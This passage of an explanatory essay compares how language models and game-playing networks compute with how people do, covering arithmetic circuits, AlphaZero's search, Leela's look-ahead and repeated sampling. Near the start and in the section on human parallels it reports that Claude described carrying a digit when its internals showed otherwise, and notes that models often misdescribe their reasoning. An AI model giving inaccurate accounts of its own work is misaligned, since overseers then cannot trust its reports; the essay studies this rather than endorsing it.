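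Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in the conversation where Claude wrote that it had carried the 1. They found the same features as before, so Claude doesn't seem to have switched to carrying there.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. In this account, many neurons each follow a simple rule, and the model outputs the answer with the most support.

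One neuron in Llama 3 8B becomes active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a number's last digit, to its size, or to two numbers being the same. For 226 − 68, several such neurons raise the score of 158, and their small effects add up.

The researchers tested four models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, when they replaced everything except the parts they had identified with average activations, the model preserved 96% of the right answer's score, on their scale. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for good performance, and 91% of these neurons fitted at least one type of rule. A neuron counted as fitting a rule if the overlap between its strongest inputs and those expected from the rule exceeded 60%, so the percentage depends on that threshold.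 The researchers used only problems that the models got right, so the results explain successes better than failures.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether a model uses the same neurons when an arithmetic problem is written as symbols, Python code or a word problem. In three Llama models, a small set of neurons mattered in all three formats. Llama 3 8B got some problems right in one format and wrong in another. For these, copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

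This test shows that the formats share neurons, but not that those neurons apply separate rules, as the heuristics account claims. The activations were copied at the last token, from the layers where the answer starts to appear. If those neurons already represent 95 in the successful run, copying their activations will deliver 95 to the other run, whatever method the model used to compute it.

### Whether the accounts conflict

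Much of the disagreement comes from different descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is active at 5, 15, 25 and so on. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a rule about last digits, while Zhou and colleagues would see a wave with a period of 10. Of the shared neurons that Naganna and colleagues classified for addition in Llama 3 8B, 596 responded to the remainder of the result and 387 to its range when the sums appeared as symbols. These are roughly the two kinds of information that Claude's paths carry. (A neuron could belong to several groups, and the largest group, with 808, responded to patterns of digits in the result.)

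Researchers still disagree about how organised the neurons are. A collection of rules can leave some sums uncovered, while a rotation works for any pair of numbers on the circle. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found are evidence of organisation, because they form groups that each handle one period and together cover many tasks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a circuit gives us reason to trust Llama on sums it has never seen, provided the circuit still determines the answer. It also describes the circuit as an "interacting plurality" instead of one self-contained mechanism, which seems to fit the evidence so far.

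*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that the best models still have trouble with carrying, which is essential to addition, and so questions whether the circuits found so far are what the models rely on or only an incidental part of the computation.

A model that gets the last digit of 6 + 9 by looking up a stored fact is doing what many people do, but getting it by rotating a point by 324° has no known human equivalent. Claude's features look more like a table of facts, while GPT-J's activations look more like a rotation. Each description may be right about its own model, or both models may use the same procedure, which looks different because it was studied with different methods.

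### Longer sums and multiplication

Most of this evidence comes from short sums in which each number is a single token. Long sums seem to involve something closer to carrying. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes a model of errors that Wen and colleagues developed for sums of ten-digit numbers. This error model calculates the carry into each column by adding up the digits to the right, giving less weight to those further away, and rounding down.

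In 36 + 59, the units add up to 15, so the tens column receives 1.5, which rounds down to a carry of 1. A little noise doesn't change this carry. In 36 + 54, the units add up to 10, so the tens column receives exactly 1. If noise lowers this to 0.98, the carry becomes 0 and the answer becomes 80 instead of 90. Wen and colleagues found that errors cluster around such boundaries. When people add on paper, the carry is either 0 or 1, with no values in between.

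People adding on paper usually start from the right, but a language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to account for any carry before it writes the digits to the right. Tanja Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that represent a three-digit number as one token. Handling each digit separately is closer to the school method than the Clock algorithm is.

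Bolton and colleagues tested whether the account of carrying errors also explains multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, from one-digit numbers up to a three-digit number times a four-digit one. It failed badly for Qwen3.5-2B, the model they examined most closely, whose errors didn't cluster around the carry boundaries. Its wrong answers were usually close, with an average error of 1.1%, and its wrong digits had an odd pattern:

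| Model | Wrong tens digits that were still correctly odd or even | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

A random wrong digit would have the same parity as the correct digit about 44% of the time, but Qwen3.5-2B often seems to get the parity right even when it gets the digit wrong. This fits well with Fourier features, since a wave with a period of 2, which separates odd from even digits, could still be accurate when the wave for the exact digit is not.

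However, the pattern was absent in Llama and Gemma, which may have been too inaccurate to show it or may multiply differently. Bolton and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so the link between the pattern and waves inside Qwen is still a guess.

### How people add

People also use both approximate size and exact facts in arithmetic, and can lose one without losing the other. In 1991, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who could no longer do exact arithmetic but still had a sense of approximate size. He might accept that 2 + 2 = 5 but would quickly reject 2 + 2 = 9.

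The wave with a period of 2 has a human parallel. Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford found in 1984 that people reject a wrong sum faster if it is odd when it should be even, or the reverse. People are also faster to reject answers that are far too large or small. So people seem to check a sum using both its rough size and a property of its last digit, much as models do.

This makes Claude's procedure less foreign than it first appears. But checking an answer is easier than producing one, and these experiments don't show that people normally find 95 by combining an approximate total with a last digit. Anyone who claims that people produce the answer as Claude does would also have to explain why carrying slowed Ashkenazi and Najjar's students.

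Claude's mistaken report of its own method has a much closer human counterpart. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour from common beliefs about why people do things, without having observed the real cause in themselves. Anthropic similarly suggested that Claude took its account of carrying from human explanations.

Children can misreport their arithmetic too. In a study published in 1998, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Most of the children began to answer so fast that they must have stopped adding and subtracting the 5, but for a while they still said they had done the calculation. In 2001, Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft found that people reported a strategy more often when the instructions favoured it. A mismatch between a method and its description therefore doesn't make a machine's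 arithmetic unlike ours, but it does make descriptions from both people and models less reliable as evidence.

The closest biological match to the circles is grid cells, which are involved in navigation. Researchers in Edvard and May-Britt Moser's laboratory described them in rats in 2005. Each cell fires at regularly spaced places as the animal moves around. Different groups of cells have different spacings, like circles with different periods, and together they can identify a position much more precisely than one group could. When the animal moves, each group's activity shifts by the right amount, which in effect adds the movement to the old position. Ila Fiete and colleagues argued in 2008 that this kind of code is well suited to such updating.

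In 2013, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues reported grid cells in people too, after recording from epilepsy patients who were exploring a virtual environment. The brain therefore probably does something like adding on several circles to keep track of location, but nobody has shown that people use grid cells to work out sums like 36 + 59. The neurons known to respond to numbers behave differently. In 2018, Esther Kutter and colleagues recorded some that responded most to one particular number of dots and less to numbers further away, so their responses had one peak instead of a repeating wave.

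Written numbers are also periodic. The last digit repeats every ten numbers and the tens digit every hundred, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are a kind of helix. Periods of 10 and 100 are therefore part of human arithmetic too, but the model uses them differently. On short sums, it seems to find the approximate size and the last digit in parallel and combine them without a separate carry, and some models may do this by rotating points on circles. Neither procedure is an established way for people to work out a sum, but rotation is further from what people do, because they do use size and parity together when they check one.

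### Written steps and calculators

All of this concerns answers that a model gives straight away. If it first writes that 6 + 9 is 15, carries the 1 and adds 3 + 5 + 1, each new token can draw on what it has already written. The carry is then in the text, and the procedure as a whole has a human counterpart in pencil-and-paper addition. The model still has to add 6 and 9 internally, but that is a much smaller step than computing the whole sum.

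Developers can teach models particular written methods of arithmetic. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) turns GASING, a method for teaching arithmetic, into a computer program and trains a model on the program's steps, written out in words. This training changes the steps the model writes, but those steps may not always be the ones that produce the answer, because models often describe their reasoning inaccurately.

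Some evidence suggests that writing out steps can change how a model adds. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a formula that predicts how accuracy changes as numbers get longer. The formula worked for Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro, perhaps because Pro uses different procedures for different lengths. The researchers then told the models to split each number into digits and write out every step. They left out the word "addition" to avoid triggering a method the models had already learned. With these instructions, the formula worked for Pro too.

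Many deployed models send large calculations to a calculator or to code instead of working them out internally. The model then only has to choose the right calculation and copy the numbers correctly, as a person with a calculator does. Ordinary software does the addition by carrying digits.

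## Tree search guided by a network, and look-ahead inside one

There is a fixed procedure for adding two numbers, but nobody has a practical one that always finds the best move in chess, so people and programs both have to consider what might happen next. The possibilities form a tree, in which each move leads to a new position and each position offers more moves. If every position has 30 legal moves, a fairly typical number, two moves by each side can be played in 810,000 ways.

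AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, uses a neural network to choose the small part of the search tree worth examining. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from only the rules. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 and losing none.

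### How AlphaZero searches

The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, called the prior, which works like a first guess about what to play. It also outputs a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that these outputs limit the breadth and depth of the tree. The program can neglect moves with a low prior, and it can stop partway down a line and use the value instead of playing to the end.

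The search itself is called Monte Carlo tree search. It consists of many simulations, each with four steps:

1. *Select.* Start at the current position and follow the tree downwards, each time taking the move with the highest selection score, until the line reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. *Expand.* Add that position to the tree.
3. *Evaluate.* Run the network on the new position to get its value and the priors of its moves.
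4. *Back up.* Return along the same line to the start. Add one visit to every move on it, and include the new value in each move's average. The value changes sign from one move to the next, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

Older versions of Monte Carlo tree search evaluated a position by playing random games from it to the end, and "Monte Carlo" refers to this randomness.

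The selection score is:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is its prior and n is its number of visits. N is the total number of visits to all moves available in that position, and c sets how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 19 visits. Move A has a value of 0.5, a prior of 0.2 and 15 visits. Move B has a value of 0.3, a prior of 0.6 and 4 visits. (The remaining moves share the last 0.2 of the prior, and each has too little of it to matter.)

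- A scores 0.5 + 0.2 × √19 / 16, or about 0.55.
- B scores 0.3 + 0.6 × √19 / 5, or about 0.82.

The program explores B, although A has done better so far. If the new position turns out to be worth 0.8 to the player, B's average rises from 0.3 to 0.4. If B's average stays at 0.3, B gets seven more visits before A's score is higher again. The second part of the formula is a bonus that shrinks as the program learns more about a move. At the end of the search, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

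Stockfish and similar programs used minimax, which assumes that both players choose the move that looks best for them, so a single wrong estimate can decide the value of a whole branch. Suppose the opponent has ten replies, all worth 0, but the network rates one of them at −0.3. Minimax then values the position at −0.3, while an average over equal visits values it at −0.03. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because the network's errors tend to cancel out. However, a reply that really is strong also counts for little until the search visits it more often and the average moves towards its true value.

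### How search trains the network

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself, running 800 simulations for each move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + penalty

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. For each move a, π_a is its share of the visits in the search and p_a is its prior. The first term trains the network to predict who will win, the second trains it to predict how the search will distribute its visits, and the penalty discourages large weights.

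If the search in the example stopped after 19 visits, A would have 79% of them and B 21%. Training would then raise A's prior from 0.2 towards 0.79 and lower B's from 0.6 towards 0.21. In a similar position later, the search would start from a better first guess and could look further with the same number of simulations. That would give the network a better target for the next round of training, and the cycle would repeat.

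People also turn analysis into intuition, which is roughly what AlphaZero's training does. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes a theory in which experts store typical arrangements of pieces in long-term memory, along with the moves that usually accompany them. A player who once spent half an hour working out a sacrifice may immediately spot a similar one years later.

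AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. This is only a difference of speed and scale, but the detailed training target is more foreign to human learning, since nobody seems to learn from an exact record of how often they considered each move.

A program that learns only from games against itself can become too well adapted to its own habits. *Reinforcement Learning* mentions this risk of overfitting. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learns in much the same way. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, although it did not play Go well. People later learned to beat KataGo with the same trick.

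### How people search

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters found better moves than strong amateurs, but they didn't look much further ahead or consider many more positions. Players typically mentioned a few dozen positions and seldom more than a hundred. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly 5 million in a one-minute search. Silver and colleagues call its search arguably more "human-like" because it is more selective than Stockfish's, which examined 70 million positions a second.

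Later studies partly revised de Groot's account. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet reported in 2004 that stronger players searched more and deeper in complicated positions. When Michael Connors and colleagues repeated de Groot's experiment in 2011, grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players. The results still supported de Groot's view that expertise depends mostly on recognising patterns.

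Chess is so complex that it is hard to measure how far ahead someone plans, so Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used a simpler game in their 2023 study. Players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*.

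The researchers fitted people's moves with a model that has a lot in common with AlphaZero. It builds a tree, extends the line that looks best so far, estimates the value of the new positions from simple features such as three pieces in a row, and passes the results back up. It also discards moves that look much worse than the best one, and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. The moves of better players fitted a deeper search, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a phone app. The model also predicted response times and eye movements, so it does more than summarize the moves. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* uses neural networks to look for ways to refine the model.

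Beginners seem to search far less. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied over 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the players. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and, before playing, judged how likely each side was to win. The model that best fit their answers simulated about six games, looking only one move ahead at each turn. It explained 81% of the variation between games in people's average estimates. A deeper search modelled on experts explained 65%, and Monte Carlo tree search explained 60% while evaluating nearly 10,000 times as many positions. This experiment didn't test how people choose moves, but Collins and colleagues report that the same model also generally captures how beginners play.

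People also adjust how far ahead they plan. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes puzzles in which people had to collect gems on a grid without crossing their own path. Some puzzles required planning only as far as the next gem and others up to eight gems ahead, and people tended to plan about as far as the puzzle required. By contrast, AlphaZero used 800 simulations for each move in training, whether the move was obvious or difficult.

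Much of AlphaZero's search has a human counterpart. Experts use intuition to narrow the options, imagine a few continuations, and judge the resulting positions without playing them out. De Groot found that players return to the same move several times and explore it further each time, which he called progressive deepening. AlphaZero's simulations also restart from the current position and often follow a line already searched.

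A player may feel that she has neglected a move, but psychologists have found no evidence that people keep visit counts for every move in every imagined position and use them to calculate a bonus. People also backtrack imperfectly, whereas a computer restores each position exactly. Nikolai Krogius, a grandmaster and psychologist, described players who imagined moving a piece and then went on treating it as if it still stood on its old square. Better memory could explain that difference without any change of procedure, so the visit counts behind the selection rule are the stronger candidate for a mechanism with no human counterpart.

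The number of positions searched matters less than it seems. With 800 simulations, AlphaZero adds at most 800 positions to its tree, which is not vastly more than a grandmaster considers. Some networks also play very well without searching a tree.

### Look-ahead without a tree

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess program built on the same principles as AlphaZero. Its network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it chooses each move in one pass, without search. The network might recognise good moves from patterns on the board, or it might work out some of the moves that could follow.

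Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for one square at a time. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded those that a smaller version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. That left about 22,500 hard puzzles.

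In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move there until White's next turn.

The researchers patched activations in the opposite direction from Pinier and colleagues. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board and inserted activations from the changed board, one square at a time.

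The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the probability of the right move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The researchers then excluded this square, the square of the first move and the square they had changed, and looked for the most important of the remaining 61. Patching that one had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

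An attention head in layer 12 seems to carry the information back to the first move. In the example, it would copy information from h4 to g6. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting that one attention weight to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Leela computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so such a large effect from one of them is strong evidence that the network uses the information. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

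Chess researchers count each player's turn as a half-move, so the rook's move to h4 is the third half-move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found traces of the fifth and seventh half-moves. "Seven moves ahead" therefore means four moves by the player and three by the opponent. The evidence is much weaker for the seventh half-move, where a probe had low accuracy, though it was more accurate than on a network with random weights.

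Search requires comparing alternative lines, not just following one, so Cruz tested Leela on 609 puzzles that each had two promising lines. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made Leela choose the other, so the network seems to represent both.

The network does not seem to look ahead in the same way in every kind of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent answered the first move by capturing the piece that had just moved. In some other kinds of puzzle, no single head mattered much. This suggests a collection of mechanisms for common combinations more than it suggests a single general search procedure, although Cruz found that the network handles the third, fifth and seventh half-moves in similar ways.

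The nearest human counterpart is a strong player seeing a combination at a glance. Nobody knows whether such a glance includes unconscious look-ahead of this kind or only a remembered pattern. Deliberate calculation is clearly different, because a person imagines one move after another and can keep going if needed, while Leela's network uses the same 15 layers for every position and represents several future moves on different squares at once.

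### Right answers that the network discards

Finding look-ahead inside Leela doesn't establish that the look-ahead decides the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activations into the move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, a middle layer preferred the right move but the final output was a different one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met the same criteria.

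The look-ahead seemed intact in the forgotten puzzles. The same squares and the same attention head mattered, and a probe could identify the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher after the right move than after the move it chose.

About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network replaced the right move with a quiet one, which gives no check and takes no piece. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favour a safe king and fewer threats from the opponent. To test whether this preference made the network discard the right moves, they added a steering vector that reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

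That is good causal evidence, but it doesn't show exactly how the network represents safety. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that the network had previously solved. Puzzles favour spectacular moves, whereas a preference for safety is probably sensible in ordinary games.

Tree search largely corrects the problem, and with enough simulations the full program finds the sacrifices that the network alone rejects. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, it gave the right move 93.1% of the visits on average. The network therefore did not match its training target, presumably because such positions are rare.

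Habit also misleads human experts. In 2008, Merim Bilalić and colleagues gave chess players a position with a familiar forced checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to squares from the first. In both cases, a tendency that usually helps gets in the way of the best move. But most of those players never found the shorter solution, while Leela had already found the right move in its middle layers. A closer human match would be a player who correctly works out a sacrifice but is then afraid to play it.

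### Planning in Sokoban and in verse

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2019 that a network trained by reinforcement learning could play Sokoban well without a tree search or a built-in model of the game. The network passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, and it solved more levels when given extra passes before its first move.

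In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found plans inside such a network. Using probes, they could predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. When they changed the activations to represent a different route, the network often followed it. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues then traced how a similar network builds its plans. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares until they meet. If a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, and another route can take its place.

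People also solve problems from both ends. In the 1950s and 1960s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described how people compare their situation with the goal and set intermediate goals to close the gap. The steps the network erases resemble backtracking. But the network extends routes for several boxes across the whole board at once, whereas people generally seem to work through one plan at a time.

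Language models can plan in a simpler way. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. That line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted a "green" feature, the model wrote a line that led up to "green", even though that word didn't rhyme. In similar tests across 25 poems, the line ended in the inserted word in 70% of cases.

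Many songwriters also pick a rhyme first and then write a line that leads to it. The model had two candidate words available and wrote a line leading to one of them. This is planning, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model tried out and compared whole lines.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess only from its own games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early layers of a different network encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but that the figure fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or may just store familiar ones in a form that the method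 can't read.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack and then tried to teach them. They took positions where AlphaZero's search had preferred one line of play to another, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated the two:

minimise Σ |v_i|, such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t

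Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations at step t of the preferred line and the worse line. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero, so the direction captures as little as possible beyond the difference between the two lines. Each direction is a candidate concept, such as a type of long-term plan.

Two filters reduced the number of candidate concepts. The first kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and apply to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that positions from AlphaZero's games accounted for better than positions from human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

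Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-stage test:

1. They tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept.
2. They studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, without any explanation in words.
3. They tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

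| Grandmaster | Right before study | Right after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where Black's pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to e3. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the black king, though it seems to waste time. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. Sacrificing a queen and provoking a weakness are both familiar ideas, but the grandmaster was surprised to see them combined for a long-term advantage.

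The gains are encouraging, but the study involved very few players and puzzles and had no control group that studied other positions. Schut and colleagues accept that the players may just have learned to expect strange moves. They think this is less likely with champions, who look for such moves anyway, but only a comparison with a control group could settle it. They present the result as a proof of concept.

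If the grandmasters learned the concepts, an idea can be missing from centuries of human play and people can still learn it. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which principles matter in a position, whereas AlphaZero combines principles more freely. In that case the knowledge is foreign, and possibly also how AlphaZero found it. A grandmaster can learn the bishop manoeuvre without keeping visit counts, just as a pupil can use a theorem without repeating the work that led to it.

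Success on new puzzles doesn't show that a grandmaster represents the concept as AlphaZero does. The players saw moves, not activations, and may have formed a different rule that picks the same moves. The filters also selected for concepts that a learner could acquire from examples. Any concept that people could never learn would probably have been among the 97.6% that the first filter removed and the grandmasters never saw.

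## Search by generating many candidates in parallel

AlphaZero uses each simulation to help choose which line of play to explore next. A language model can search more simply, by making many separate attempts at a problem and keeping one. In more elaborate versions, a model improves on the best earlier attempts, or explores several possibilities in its activations without generating text.

### Repeated sampling

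A language model can answer the same question differently each time because the software usually picks tokens at random, according to the model's probabilities. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability of p = .01 of answering correctly on each attempt, the probability that it produces at least one correct answer in k = 500 independent attempts is about .993.

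The formula works for a single problem, but it can be badly misleading when applied, as it often is, to a success rate averaged over many problems. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at 100 problems. If p is .01 for every problem, 500 attempts at each will solve about 99 of them. If the model always solves one problem and never solves the others, 500 attempts at each will still solve only one. Attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same problems because they share its gaps in knowledge.

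*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard, the expected coverage would have been 86%. The Pythia models solved none of the problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

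Repeated sampling can help a model solve many more problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Repeated sampling can also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24% and cost $39.

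These models are old now, but a more lasting limitation of the result is that the same tests both identified the successful fixes and determined the score. A developer with a new bug often has no such test, so a person or a program has to choose among 250 proposed fixes.

### Majority voting

When there is no way to check the answers, the usual method is to take the most common one. If each attempt is right with probability .6, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability .648, and a majority of 101 with probability about .98.

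Voting makes things worse when a model tends to make the same mistake. Suppose it drops the carry in 36 + 59 on 60% of attempts, answering 85, and correctly answers 95 on the other 40%. A majority vote over three attempts is then right 35.2% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 attempts almost always gives 85. If the wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, 95 could win with 40% of the votes.

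*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = .3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones. However many attempts we add, they can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, so at ρ = .1 a thousand attempts are worth only about ten. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt didn't fix this in the mathematics competition that the paper describes.

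The effective number of votes measures how much the result varies, not whether it is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that the error rate of a very large vote approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, where more votes can't help.

Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time, so the paper's interpretation that the group "knows" the answer is generous.

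Written reasoning has mixed effects on voting. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with and without it, using 74,944 samples. Reasoning made the wrong answers more alike, which hurts voting, but reduced the number of problems where this matters by a factor of 2.7. None of the seven methods tested for giving more weight to confident answers reliably beat a simple majority.

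### Selection by a verifier

A verifier is a program or model that checks each attempt. A proof checker is the ideal case because it accepts only valid proofs, so one valid proof among thousands of attempts is enough. Most verifiers are less reliable, and their mistakes matter more when right answers are rare.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 10 are right. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones will accept about 60, of which only 10 are right, and more attempts will not improve that ratio.

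Brown and colleagues found such a gap on a set of mathematics problems. As Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 attempts to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried choosing answers by voting and with a reward model, a network trained to score answers. The larger improvement in accuracy from these two methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Several model judges can also make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors are about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Debate between models also did not reliably outperform voting for the same amount of computation in work cited by Richardson and colleagues. In standard debates between similar models, each round left their beliefs unchanged on average.

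### Parallel reasoning in commercial systems

Developers have disclosed some uses of parallel attempts, usually without enough detail to reconstruct the method. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 78.2% to 84.8% with computation equivalent to 256 samples and a learned scoring model. In August 2025, Google said Gemini 2.5 Deep Think explores many ideas at once and can revise or combine them, but it didn't disclose the number of ideas.

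Other systems divide a task among agents instead of repeating it. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent gives separate questions to subagents. The system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own test. Anthropic also said that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times as many for single agents, so some of the gain may come from using more tokens. In January 2026, Moonshot AI said that its Kimi K2.5 model could direct up to 100 subagents.

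Extra computation could also go towards one longer attempt instead of many parallel ones. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two options in a simplified mathematical model. In the cases it plots, parallel attempts do better when the correlation between errors is 0 or 0.2, and one longer attempt does better when it is 0.5 or 0.8.

### Asking the same person twice

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and later, without warning, asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

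The gain was about a tenth of what a second person's guess would have added. It rose to about a third when the second guess came three weeks later, perhaps because people had partly forgotten the first. So one person's errors are correlated too, and averaging several answers from one model has a weak human counterpart. The difference, as with GRPO's groups of answers, is that a person can't make hundreds of attempts unaffected by the earlier ones.

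Groups of people are much better than individuals at generating many candidates in parallel. Juries vote, and thousands of people can enter the same competition. People also bring different knowledge to a problem, so their errors may be less alike than the errors in repeated samples from a single model. Repeated sampling searches the way human groups already do, except that every member is the same model.

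### Evolving programs

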